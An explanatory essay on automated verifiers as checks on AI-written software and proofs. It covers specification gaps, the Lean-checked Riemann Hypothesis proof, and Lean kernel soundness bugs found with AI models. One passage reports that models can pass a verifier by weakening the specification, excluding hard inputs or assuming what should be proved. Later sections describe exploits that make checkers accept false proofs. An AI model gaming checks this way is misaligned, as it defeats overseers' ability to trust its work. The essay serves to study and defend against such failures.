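# Automated verifiers as the default checker for AI systems, and the limits of machine-checkable specifications

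## What does an automated verifier check, and what does it take on trust?

An automated verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as a single function, an operating system or a mathematical proof, by a fixed rule. The verifier checks whether the work meets a specification, which is a written condition that a machine can check. Test suites, type checkers, solvers and proof checkers are all automated verifiers, and programmers were using them before language models could write code.

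Interest in automated verifiers has grown because AI systems now write more code and mathematics than people can read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, that he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. He supplied the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check every step of an argument, instead of in ordinary prose. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later, as Hindustan Times reports in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checker established whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, but a person has to read the final statement to determine whether it is the Riemann Hypothesis as mathematicians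 mean it.

### The kinds of verifier

A unit test runs the code on one input and compares the result with an answer the programmer wrote down beforehand. For example, `my_sort([1,3,2])` should give `[1,2,3]`. A test suite is a collection of these tests, and it checks only the inputs they contain. If the programmer and the language model both miss an awkward case, such as a number too large for the machine to store, the tests pass even though the code is broken. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes this weakness.

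For a property-based test, the programmer writes a condition that every output must meet. A tool such as the Python library Hypothesis then generates thousands of random inputs and checks the condition on each. That is far more than anyone would write by hand, but still a finite number. A runtime check evaluates a similar condition while the finished program is in use. It covers every input that occurs, but, as Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization*, it catches an error only when something triggers it.

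Type checkers read a program's source code without running it and reject it if it combines values of the wrong kinds, such as a number and a list where the code needs two numbers. Some languages have much more precise types. A refinement type attaches a condition to a value, such as "an integer greater than zero". A dependent type can refer to other values, so that a matrix multiplication compiles only if the first matrix has as many columns as the second has rows. The checker's verdict holds for all inputs, but it covers only the properties that the types express.

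A solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. To verify a program with one, a tool translates the sentence "some input makes this program violate its specification" into a formula. If the solver establishes that no values satisfy the formula, no such input exists. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes Autoharness, which applies this method to a code library by calling every eligible function with symbolic inputs, placeholders that stand for any value.

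A proof checker needs a person or an AI model to find a complete proof, which it then checks step by step. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a small part of the program called the kernel does this checking, so the rest can be large and clumsy without making the check less reliable.

The software company Galois, on its page *formal methods*, illustrates the difference between testing and proof with a nuclear reactor function that returns true if a temperature is below 2,200. A tester would try some values on either side of the limit, while a verifier takes a contract (true for every temperature below 2,200, false for every other) and proves that the function meets it for every value the number can have. The example also happens to show that a proof can succeed when the contract omits part of the task. Galois describes the task as shutting the reactor down when readings fall outside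 a safe range, but the contract sets only an upper limit. A reading of −500 degrees therefore counts as valid, even though it is below absolute zero in both Celsius and Fahrenheit and so presumably comes from a broken sensor.

People also use language models to assess work. Like an automated verifier, a model judge returns a verdict, but it follows no fixed rule, and its verdict guarantees nothing about any class of inputs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether an English requirement matched a formal specification, using pairs for which the right answer was known. Averaged over matching and mismatched pairs, the model was right in 79.6 to 84.0 percent of cases, depending on the formal language. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, it rejected 20 percent of the faithful specifications and missed a quarter of the cases in which the defect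 was in the English text. Adding a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors to the prompt raised the scores by 3 to 5 points, so the verdict depends on how the question is put.

Some systems use a model judge alongside a proof checker because a proof checker can't interpret English. In *QEDIA* (2026), a framework for verifying quantum programs, a language model checks whether the formal statements express the mathematics of the task, while Lean checks the proofs and lists the axioms they use.

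### From intention to behaviour in the world

Any verdict involves a sequence that runs from intention to specification to implementation to behaviour. The intention is what the people who asked for the work want from it, whether or not they wrote it down. The implementation is the code itself, and the behaviour is what that code does on a real machine among other programs. Each of the last three can fail to match the one before it.

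Lahiri gives a small example of how a specification can differ from what the user intended. Someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. For `[1,2,3,2,4]`, that could mean `[1,2,3,4]`, which keeps one copy of each number, or `[1,3,4]`, which drops every repeated number. Either reading makes a good specification, and a verifier will check code against whichever one it receives. No automated verifier checks whether the specification matches the intention, because the intention is not among its inputs.

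An automated verifier checks whether an implementation meets its specification. Tests check this for a finite number of inputs, while proofs cover all inputs to the program that somebody chose to verify. For example, OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, took the small driver programs that open-source projects already use to test their libraries with random data. Claude then proved in Rocq that these drivers do not crash on any input below 64 megabytes.

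*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example of what a proof of this kind can miss. A library hands out data in chunks, and the driver opens a stream, reads once and closes it, which is provably safe. But the library's read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. A program that reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests 40 more will read 16 bytes past the end. The proof about the driver is correct, but the library still has a memory error that ordinary use could trigger.

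The last link is between the code and its behavior when it runs. Tests partly cover this link because they execute the real program on a real machine. A proof concerns a mathematical model of the program, so what it covers depends on where that model begins. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The paper names the compiler as a remaining risk, because the proofs concern the source code, while the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler.

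Verifying the compiled program directly avoids that gap. OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code both do this, and Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to verify the encryption library of the messaging app Signal in November 2026. This approach requires a formal description of the processor and the operating system, which must itself be correct. In Libnanews' account, *Signal*, about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. The result covers one library, compiled for one type of processor, with assumptions in place of the low-level cryptographic components. It does not cover the whole app or the phone it runs on, so Tom's Hardware went too far when it concluded, in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, that Signal is safe.

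Everything that must be correct for a verdict to hold makes up the trusted base of the verifier. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, are unusually explicit about theirs. They verified 16,700 lines of code, most of it in or for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, with the help of 237,000 lines of Lean. They trust:

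- the Rust compiler, and the two tools that translate Rust code into Lean
- the Lean kernel, and some compiled proof procedures alongside it
- descriptions of processor instructions that they transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals
- other programmers, who must respect the library's preconditions when they call it
- their own specifications, which have to capture the published cryptographic standards.

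Lean checks the proofs and all the intermediate lemmas, so no one has to take them on trust. That is why most of the proving could be left to AI agents. But the proofs establish only that the code computes the right results and does not crash. They do not cover whether its timing leaks secrets, which users of cryptography care about a great deal, although the programmers wrote the code in a style intended to prevent such leaks.

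Real projects can have more links than the basic chain. FlashProve is an Anthropic prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve's developers do not promise that the three agree, and a person has to check by reading the Lean statements by hand.

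### The sets I and S

Some notation helps to keep the links apart. Let a behaviour be an input together with what the program does with it. For a sorting program, taking `[3,1,2]` and returning `[1,2,3]` is one behaviour. Let *I* be the set of behaviours that people want, *S* the set that the specification allows, and *B* the set that a given program actually has. A proof of correctness establishes

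*B* ⊆ *S*

which means that every behaviour of the program lies in *S*. A test suite establishes this only for the part of *B* that belongs to the tested inputs. What people hope for is *B* ⊆ *I*. A proof of *B* ⊆ *S* guarantees that only if *S* ⊆ *I* holds as well, and nothing in the proof bears on whether it does.

The specification is faithful when *S* = *I*. It is too weak if *S* includes work outside *I*, which is then wrongly accepted, and too strong if *S* excludes work in *I*, which is then wrongly rejected. The same specification can be too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

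*B* and *S* have exact definitions once someone has fixed the programming language and the specification, but *I* does not. Nobody has a list of its members, the people who want the software may disagree about them, and they often discover part of what they want only when a program does something they had not thought to forbid. Writing about AI-driven verification in *Cyber Defence*, Metz makes the related practical point that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people start using an application. It seems best to treat *I* as a way of stating the problem rather than as something one could compute and compare with *S*.

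### Sorting a list

The gap between *S* and *I* appears even in a task as simple as sorting. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. Amster and colleagues consider a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. Nothing in an empty list is out of order, so the program meets the specification, and a verifier will prove that it does.

This mistake is easy to make in practice. The Imperial College London essay presents a property-based test for sorting as a step beyond fixed examples, but the test checks only that no element is greater than the next one. The always-empty program passes on every random list the tool generates, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to compare. The two ordinary unit tests printed just above the property-based test would have caught that program.

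The obvious repair is to tie the output to the input, and it takes a few attempts to get right. For the input `[3,1,3]`:

| Condition on the output | An unwanted output that still passes |
|---|---|
| ascending | `[]` |
| ascending, as long as the input | `[0,0,0]` |
| ascending, as long as the input, with the same distinct values | `[1,1,3]` |
| ascending, with each value as often as in the input | none |

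The last row is the textbook specification, which *Loop invariants* (2012) states in two clauses: the output is in increasing order, and it is a permutation of the input. For a given list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies both clauses. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction on the length of the list. An empty list has only one permutation. For a longer list, any two outputs that meet the specification must both start with the smallest number in the input. Removing that number from each leaves two sorted permutations of the same shorter list, which are equal by the induction hypothesis.

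A proof about a sorting program does not always show that the program sorts. *Permission-Based Separation Logic for Multithreaded Java Programs* (2014) proves that a mergesort, a common sorting method, uses memory safely and returns a list of the right length. It states that it does not prove that the program sorts the list, because this would have required a richer specification language. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the same two conditions.

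The textbook specification can allow more than one correct output when the items are records, because the uniqueness proof relies on two numbers of equal rank being the same number. If Ann is 30, Bob is 25 and Cem is 30, then sorting them by age can correctly give either Bob, Ann, Cem or Bob, Cem, Ann. If the list started in alphabetical order, people may well expect the names to stay alphabetical within each age. Programmers call a sort that preserves the order of such ties stable, and the specification needs a separate condition to require this. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) proves stability in several forms. In this example, one of them means that sorting by name and then by age gives the same list as a single sort by age with ties broken by name.

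Ties can also cause the opposite error. If the order of tied entries doesn't matter, a unit test that accepts only Bob, Ann, Cem will reject an acceptable sort that orders them differently.

Both clauses concern only what goes in and what comes out, so they can't exclude a program that produces the right output in an unacceptable way. A program could satisfy them by trying every ordering of the list until it found an ascending one, which for twenty items might mean going through 2.4 billion billion orderings. Another could use up all the machine's memory before reaching the right answer, or secretly send a copy of the list to a stranger. To exclude such programs, somebody has to widen the notion of a behaviour to include time, memory and messages sent, and then write conditions for those too.

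### Soundness, and two senses of "complete"

A verifier is sound if it never accepts work that violates the specification. Soundness therefore depends on what is specified. Two passing unit tests are a sound check that a program sorts those two lists, but not that it sorts every list. Soundness also doesn't depend on whether the specification is right, so a sound verifier can accept a program that always returns an empty list if the specification allows it.

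"Complete" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Applied to a verifier or a method of proof, it means that the method can confirm every true claim, so every program that meets its specification can pass the check. Few useful methods achieve this. Solvers run out of time, and *Proving Correctness and Completeness of Normal Programs*, on logic programming, gives an example of a program that meets a specification but that the paper's own proof method cannot confirm. Sufficiently expressive systems can never be complete, since Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a mechanical list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Incompleteness wastes effort on work that was already correct, but it does not lead anyone to rely on work that is wrong.

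A specification is "complete" if it leaves out nothing that matters, or *S* ⊆ *I*. Lahiri uses the word this way, calling a specification complete if it rejects incorrect implementations and sound if it rejects no valid ones, or *I* ⊆ *S*. A sound specification in this sense is different from a sound verifier. The completeness of a specification is also independent of the completeness of a verifier. A verifier that could confirm every true claim about ascending order would still pass the empty list.

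The second sense has become more pressing for AI-written work. AI agents are getting better at finding proofs, so more of what is true of a program can be proved, but a better proof still doesn't cover a condition that nobody wrote down. Lim and colleagues, who have a stake in the question because they build specifications, argue that the bottleneck has already moved from how to prove to what to prove.

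## Why make automated verification the default where correctness is explicit?

The case for making an automated verifier the default check is strong where somebody has already written down the right condition. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would move formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, from research into ordinary engineering. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, went further and proposed rebuilding the most widely used software, from cryptography to compilers, with proofs included. He created the proof tool Lean, and his essay is partly an argument for choosing it, so his claims about proof in general deserve more weight than his claims about tools.

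### Why a checker can referee a model

Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, because a checker only has to confirm the steps it is given, while a prover has to choose them. If a proof is twenty moves long, with ten plausible moves at every point, a blind search has up to 10²⁰ sequences to try, while the checker looks at twenty moves. Real provers don't search blindly, and a single step can involve a long calculation, but the difference is still enormous. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, the Riemann Hypothesis was open for 167 years, and one checker checked all 17 million lines of its proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

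This turns an unreliable author into a merely expensive one. Suppose that each attempt by a model is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. With a sound verifier that also accepts every correct attempt, the first accepted attempt arrives after 1/*p* tries on average, and it meets the specification. Now replace the verifier with a reviewer who accepts every good attempt but also lets through a share *e* of the bad ones. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

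(1 − *p*)*e* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

If half of a model's attempts are correct and a reviewer accepts one in a hundred of the wrong ones, about 1 percent of the accepted work is wrong. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the share rises to about half, even though the reviewer is just as careful. The same calculation applies when the reviewer is a model. Letting a model retry repeatedly is safe only if the check never accepts a bad attempt, which is why Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. False steps in a proof do no harm, however many the model invents, because the checker rejects them and the model has to start again.

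A checker also applies the same rule to the last line as to the first, however confident the author sounds, which people find hard to do. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the computer "way pickier than I am". In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and, as Xataka reports, would only say that they were 99 percent sure. Hales then started a project to have a machine check the proof, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

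Finally, a proof covers every input. De Moura imagines an AI system that rewrites an encryption library and introduces a branch that depends on the secret key. The code returns the right answers, so it passes all its tests, but an attacker who measures how long it takes to run can learn something about the key. Requiring a proof that the running time never depends on the key would expose the flaw. This works only if the specification covers timing, which SymCrypt's does not.

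### What a proof costs

These advantages are not new, but for decades very few software companies used formal verification. The usual example of the effort involved is seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and Kleppmann reports that proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs.

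For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs needed to remove them. Kleppmann adds that users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs, so a developer may skip a proof even when it would save users and developers together more than it costs. AI changes both sides of the comparison by making proofs cheaper and producing a lot of code that no person has thought through.

Verification now takes less human work because people no longer have to write most of the lines in a proof, though proofs have not become much shorter. The SymCrypt project has about 14 lines of Lean for every line of verified code, the same order of magnitude as seL4.

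### What models can now prove

A year ago models could write programs with proofs of correctness only when the programs were small, and not reliably. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it meets the specification. The models had five attempts for most tasks. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 percent in Lean, although a handful of the specifications had trivial solutions. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to a solver, while Lean needs a more explicit proof, which probably explains much of the difference.

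By July 2026 a general coding model could write proofs that take experts hours or days. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 write new proofs without access to the internet or the old versions. After each failed attempt the model received the failing line, the error message and the remaining goal, and it could try up to thirty times. It proved every lemma, 79 percent of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, including the locks that stop two threads from changing the same data at once. Kan and colleagues put the success rates of earlier systems for Rocq at roughly 12 to 48 percent, mostly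 on easier material.

However, the model had a good deal of help from existing work on Iris. Experts had already chosen the definitions, stated the lemmas and put them in a workable order, which is a large part of any such project. Their proofs are also public, so the model's training data may have included them. Kan and colleagues reply that the model's proofs differ from the originals except where the lemma is trivial. They also had it prove 72 lemmas that had not yet been proved in Lean, though close counterparts had been proved in Rocq.

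Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used a verifier to train models, not only to check their final output. On programs held out from training, the share for which a model produced verified code rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent in DafnyBench, a collection that includes textbook algorithms and small libraries. It rose from 56.3 to 100 percent in SWE-Proof, which draws on real repairs to widely used Python projects. The proofs in SWE-Proof concern a separate program that captures what the repair should do, and success with them did not carry over fully to the working software. When the model also had to deliver the repair itself, 72.5 percent of the held-out repairs passed the project's own tests, up from 59.6 percent.

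These results count against some of de Moura's advice about tools, though the general case for proof does not require everyone to adopt Lean. He argues that solvers that return only pass or fail give an AI system nothing to learn from. But the models Bursuc and colleagues tested did best in Dafny, which relies on a solver, and Ma and colleagues built their training signal from a solver-based verifier's reports of which conditions failed and where.

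### Can people keep up by reading?

Easily produced proofs matter more because people cannot review AI-written code as fast as models produce it. De Moura mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. A reviewer who managed 300 lines an hour would need more than eight working weeks to read it once. De Moura also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that he accepts all of a model's changes without reading them. Even reviewed code can contain serious flaws, and De Moura recalls Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people.

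This evidence is suggestive but thin. Karpathy was describing his own habits, and he later set out a more cautious routine for code he cares about. A person introduced Heartbleed, long before language models were writing software. The examples do support the claims that reviewers miss serious errors even in code written at human speed, and that code now arrives faster than people can write it.

### A proof that people accepted before they understood it

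The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows how checking a proof in Lean can take the place of reading it. Eight days before Alpöge announced the proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that somebody claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka summarises them as follows: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities went through all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

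The statement came from Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics on which Alpöge's code builds. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it well over a year earlier. It fits on one line, and in ordinary notation it reads, for every complex number *s*:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

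Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because a function in Lean must return something for every input, even though ζ has no value at 1.

A number theorist can read the line in a minute, but its meaning depends on the definitions it is built on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it after the Riemann Hypothesis, or redefine ordinary numbers so that a familiar formula means something else. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. To rule out a redefinition, the community put that statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

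Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, which several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were meanwhile still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Masullo was writing without AI. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo because his draft was unfinished.

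The Lean proof may no longer be too long for anyone to read. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Alpöge also admitted that he was joking when he said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an account for mathematicians, which had reached 265 pages in late November and still had gaps.

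The result is also not yet fully accepted. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

### What makes correctness explicit

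Mathematicians could accept the proof without trusting Alpöge or Claude because the statement was short, stable and public, and other people had written it before the work was finished. A specification makes correctness explicit to the extent that it has these properties, and software specifications often lack some of them.

A specification's length matters because more people can read a short one. Ma and colleagues count a median of 16 lines per specification in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof. Few people outside the project will read all 26,000 lines of specification and machine description behind the Signal proof.

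When a specification stays the same, scrutiny of it accumulates. The Riemann Hypothesis has not changed since 1859, so every mathematician who has thought about it has helped settle what it means. When a company changes what its software should do, someone has to examine the new specification from scratch. Publishing a specification also brings in readers who gain nothing when a check passes, perhaps including a rival who wants to find a mistake.

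If the specification can change during the work, a model can pass by changing it. According to Ma and colleagues, a model can weaken what the program must guarantee, exclude difficult inputs, or tell the verifier to assume what should be proved. Their system therefore compares the returned specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. A problem found by either check overrides the verifier's approval. Kan and colleagues likewise check that the model has not altered or dropped any of the lemmas. De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true only if someone makes these checks.

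Independence guards against shared mistakes. If Claude had written both the statement and the proof, one misunderstanding could have shaped both, and the checkers would still have accepted the result. Similarly, De Moura argues that a vendor supplying both the AI system and the verifier has a conflict of interest, so he wants the verifier to be open source and outside any single company's control.

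Metz points out that mathematics has had settled rules for centuries, whereas anyone verifying an application must first write down how it should behave. The best candidates for verification are components whose job has a standard description, and de Moura's list includes cryptography, compression, parsers and compilers. For instance, a compression library should return the original data after compressing and decompressing it, and an AI agent proved that lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used library zlib, does this.

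De Moura also suggests using a slow program as the specification, provided that it is simple enough for anyone to see that it is right. An AI system then writes a fast program and proves that

fast(*x*) = slow(*x*) for every input *x*.

A program that sorts a list by trying every ordering is too slow to use in practice, but it would work well as the specification for a faster program.

### A default check and a sole check

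An automated verifier is the default check if work has to pass it before anyone relies on that work, unless there is a good reason for an exception. It is the sole check if passing it is enough for the work to be accepted. The arguments above mostly support using verifiers as the default check rather than the sole one.

Kleppmann comes close to recommending automated verification as the only check on code. He hopes people will stop looking at AI-written programs that come with proofs, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. But source code already settles nearly everything a program will do, while a specification usually settles only part of it. The AI system decides the rest, and nobody looks at the result. Kleppmann does accept that people will still have to ask whether the properties proved are the ones they cared about. According to Lean's reference manual, the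 same condition applies to its tool for rechecking proofs, whose result is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning.

The people who build these systems tend to keep other checks. Bursuc and colleagues hid unit tests from the model for some of their Lean tasks and ran them on the finished programs. Ma and colleagues did much the same with the projects' own tests. De Moura calls testing and proof complementary, since tests are quick and often turn up surprises. Even with the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had to read the statement, but the checkers let them say something useful about the proof without reading all of it first. The main practical benefit of a default check is that people can spend their time on the part that a machine can't assess.

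### Do proofs need readers?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to formal program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, use it in their own work and fail to find a mistake, not merely because a formal derivation exists. They thought proofs about programs could never earn the same belief because they are too long and dull to attract such readers.

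The Riemann Hypothesis proof is hard to reconcile with this view. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain of it while others were still checking the code. No one had yet explained the proof's ideas. The referees of the Kepler proof needed four years of reading to become about as confident.

People still scrutinised one another's work, but much of their scrutiny went to the statement, the library and the checkers instead of the steps of the proof. Mathematicians had vetted the statement, third parties had written their own checkers, and dozens of volunteers repeated the compilation. Thousands of other proofs also rely on the library and the checkers, so confidence in them can grow through use. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought this could not happen with program proofs.

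Readers get more from a proof than certainty. Checking a proof used to mean following its reasoning, but *Hindustan Times* observes that Lean has separated the two. Alpöge concedes that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand (quoted from the New York Times in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). The explanation is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Users of a compression library don't need an explanation as long as they get their data back, though the engineers who maintain the library may need one.

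The objection is strongest when the specification is private. If a company's model writes the program, the specification and the proof, and nobody outside the company sees them, people may have scrutinized the checker thoroughly without anyone scrutinizing the condition it checks. Published verifications can escape scrutiny too. De Moura recounts how a group at the National University of Singapore set out to verify Rabia, a protocol that lets computers on a network agree on a result. The group found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia that had gone unnoticed across two separate tools.

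## Can the checker, or the software beneath it, be wrong?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. A verdict from Lean also relies on the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, the runtime (support code that manages memory and files while a Lean program runs), the operating system and the processor. In 2026 people found faults in Lean's kernel, runtime and compiled code, usually with the help of AI models.

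### The small kernel

A proof assistant's kernel checks every finished proof from the beginning, so the software that interprets notation, fills in obvious steps and searches for lemmas can go wrong without doing harm. Designers keep the kernel small so that people can read all of it and others can write a second version to compare with it.

One error in the checker's kernel can make every proof it accepts unreliable. In standard logic a contradiction proves any statement, so if the kernel accepts both *P* and "not *P*", it can also accept a proof of any other claim, including a false one.

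1. *P* holds, so "*P* or *Q*" holds.
2. *P* does not hold, so *Q* must.

Lean has a proposition named False, which by design has no proof, and a rule that derives every other statement from it. One accepted proof of False is therefore enough to "prove" that a program full of bugs meets its specification.

A fault in the kernel doesn't make earlier theorems wrong. A proof that doesn't use the faulty part is as good as before, and anyone can confirm this by rechecking it with the repaired kernel. But people most need a kernel for proofs that nobody has read, and until the fault is repaired, the kernel's approval is not a sufficient reason to believe them.

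### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century without success.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published Lean code, made with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the conjecture. Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both accepted it. This account comes from a postmortem by de Moura, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

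The two checkers failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's users can define new data types in terms of existing ones, and the kernel translates some of these definitions into a simpler internal form. The translation dropped certain arguments, so the kernel never checked them, and an ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof of False. Nanoda did check those arguments, but it was missing a check on the name of a type. Kumar's proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel skipped and that the old version of nanoda checked but accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's.

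On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False and filed a report. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a new release followed. The release notice, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), warned that the fault also affected comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors.

De Moura describes the fault as a mistake in the kernel's code rather than a hole in Lean's logic. He also points out that nobody could have triggered it by writing the definition in ordinary Lean, because the software in front of the kernel catches the bad argument. The exploit had to pass the definition directly to the kernel. The trusted kernel therefore missed an error that the software in front of it catches, even though users aren't supposed to need to trust that software.

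Kumar had a commercial reason to publish the disproof. According to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used it when launching a company built on a rival checker, and everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

Kumar thought it was a coincidence that his proof fitted a just-reported nanoda fault, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. That seems plausible, because Lean's developers had fixed another kernel fault only six days before the Collatz report. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found that fault with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It mattered less in practice, because a hostile program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already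 had more direct ways to cheat.

### The faults that followed

Lean's developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026) lists twelve changes, some of which fix soundness faults while others only add checks. Two of the faults, including the one behind the Collatz case, could also mislead people who used comparator with only Lean's own kernel.

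Three more routes to False turned up by mid-September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all of them with the company's internal models. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the faults and how other checkers fared:

| Kind of fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel stored earlier comparisons in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions | nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built |
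| The kernel treated a case it could not resolve as a "no" instead of rejecting the proof | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The same release adds defences against faults that nobody has found yet. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for new data types. Lean also won't build with old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Few people who rely on a Lean theorem would realise they are also trusting GMP.

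The evidence doesn't show that Lean's kernel is unusually poor. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The cluster of reports in Lean is probably due more to how hard people and models were searching than to a sudden decline in its code. Still, each bug they find makes it harder to believe that none remain.

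Selsam's three faults all require deliberately constructed input, so they pose the most risk to people who accept proofs from strangers and little risk to a team that writes and checks its own Lean code in the ordinary way.

### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

A checker can also accept a falsehood without breaking any of its own rules if a proof causes it to trust something else. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof is famously hard, and Anthropic's version in Lean has 13 million lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a “proof” short enough to fit in a screenshot.

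The trick depends on native evaluation. A Lean proof sometimes needs the result of a long calculation, which the kernel can work out slowly by applying logical definitions. With native evaluation, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code and runs it, and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. Trail of Bits found a text-handling function that, in an extreme case, returned an empty piece of text according to its logical definition but a non-empty one when compiled. These two results contradict each other, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from a contradiction in one more step.

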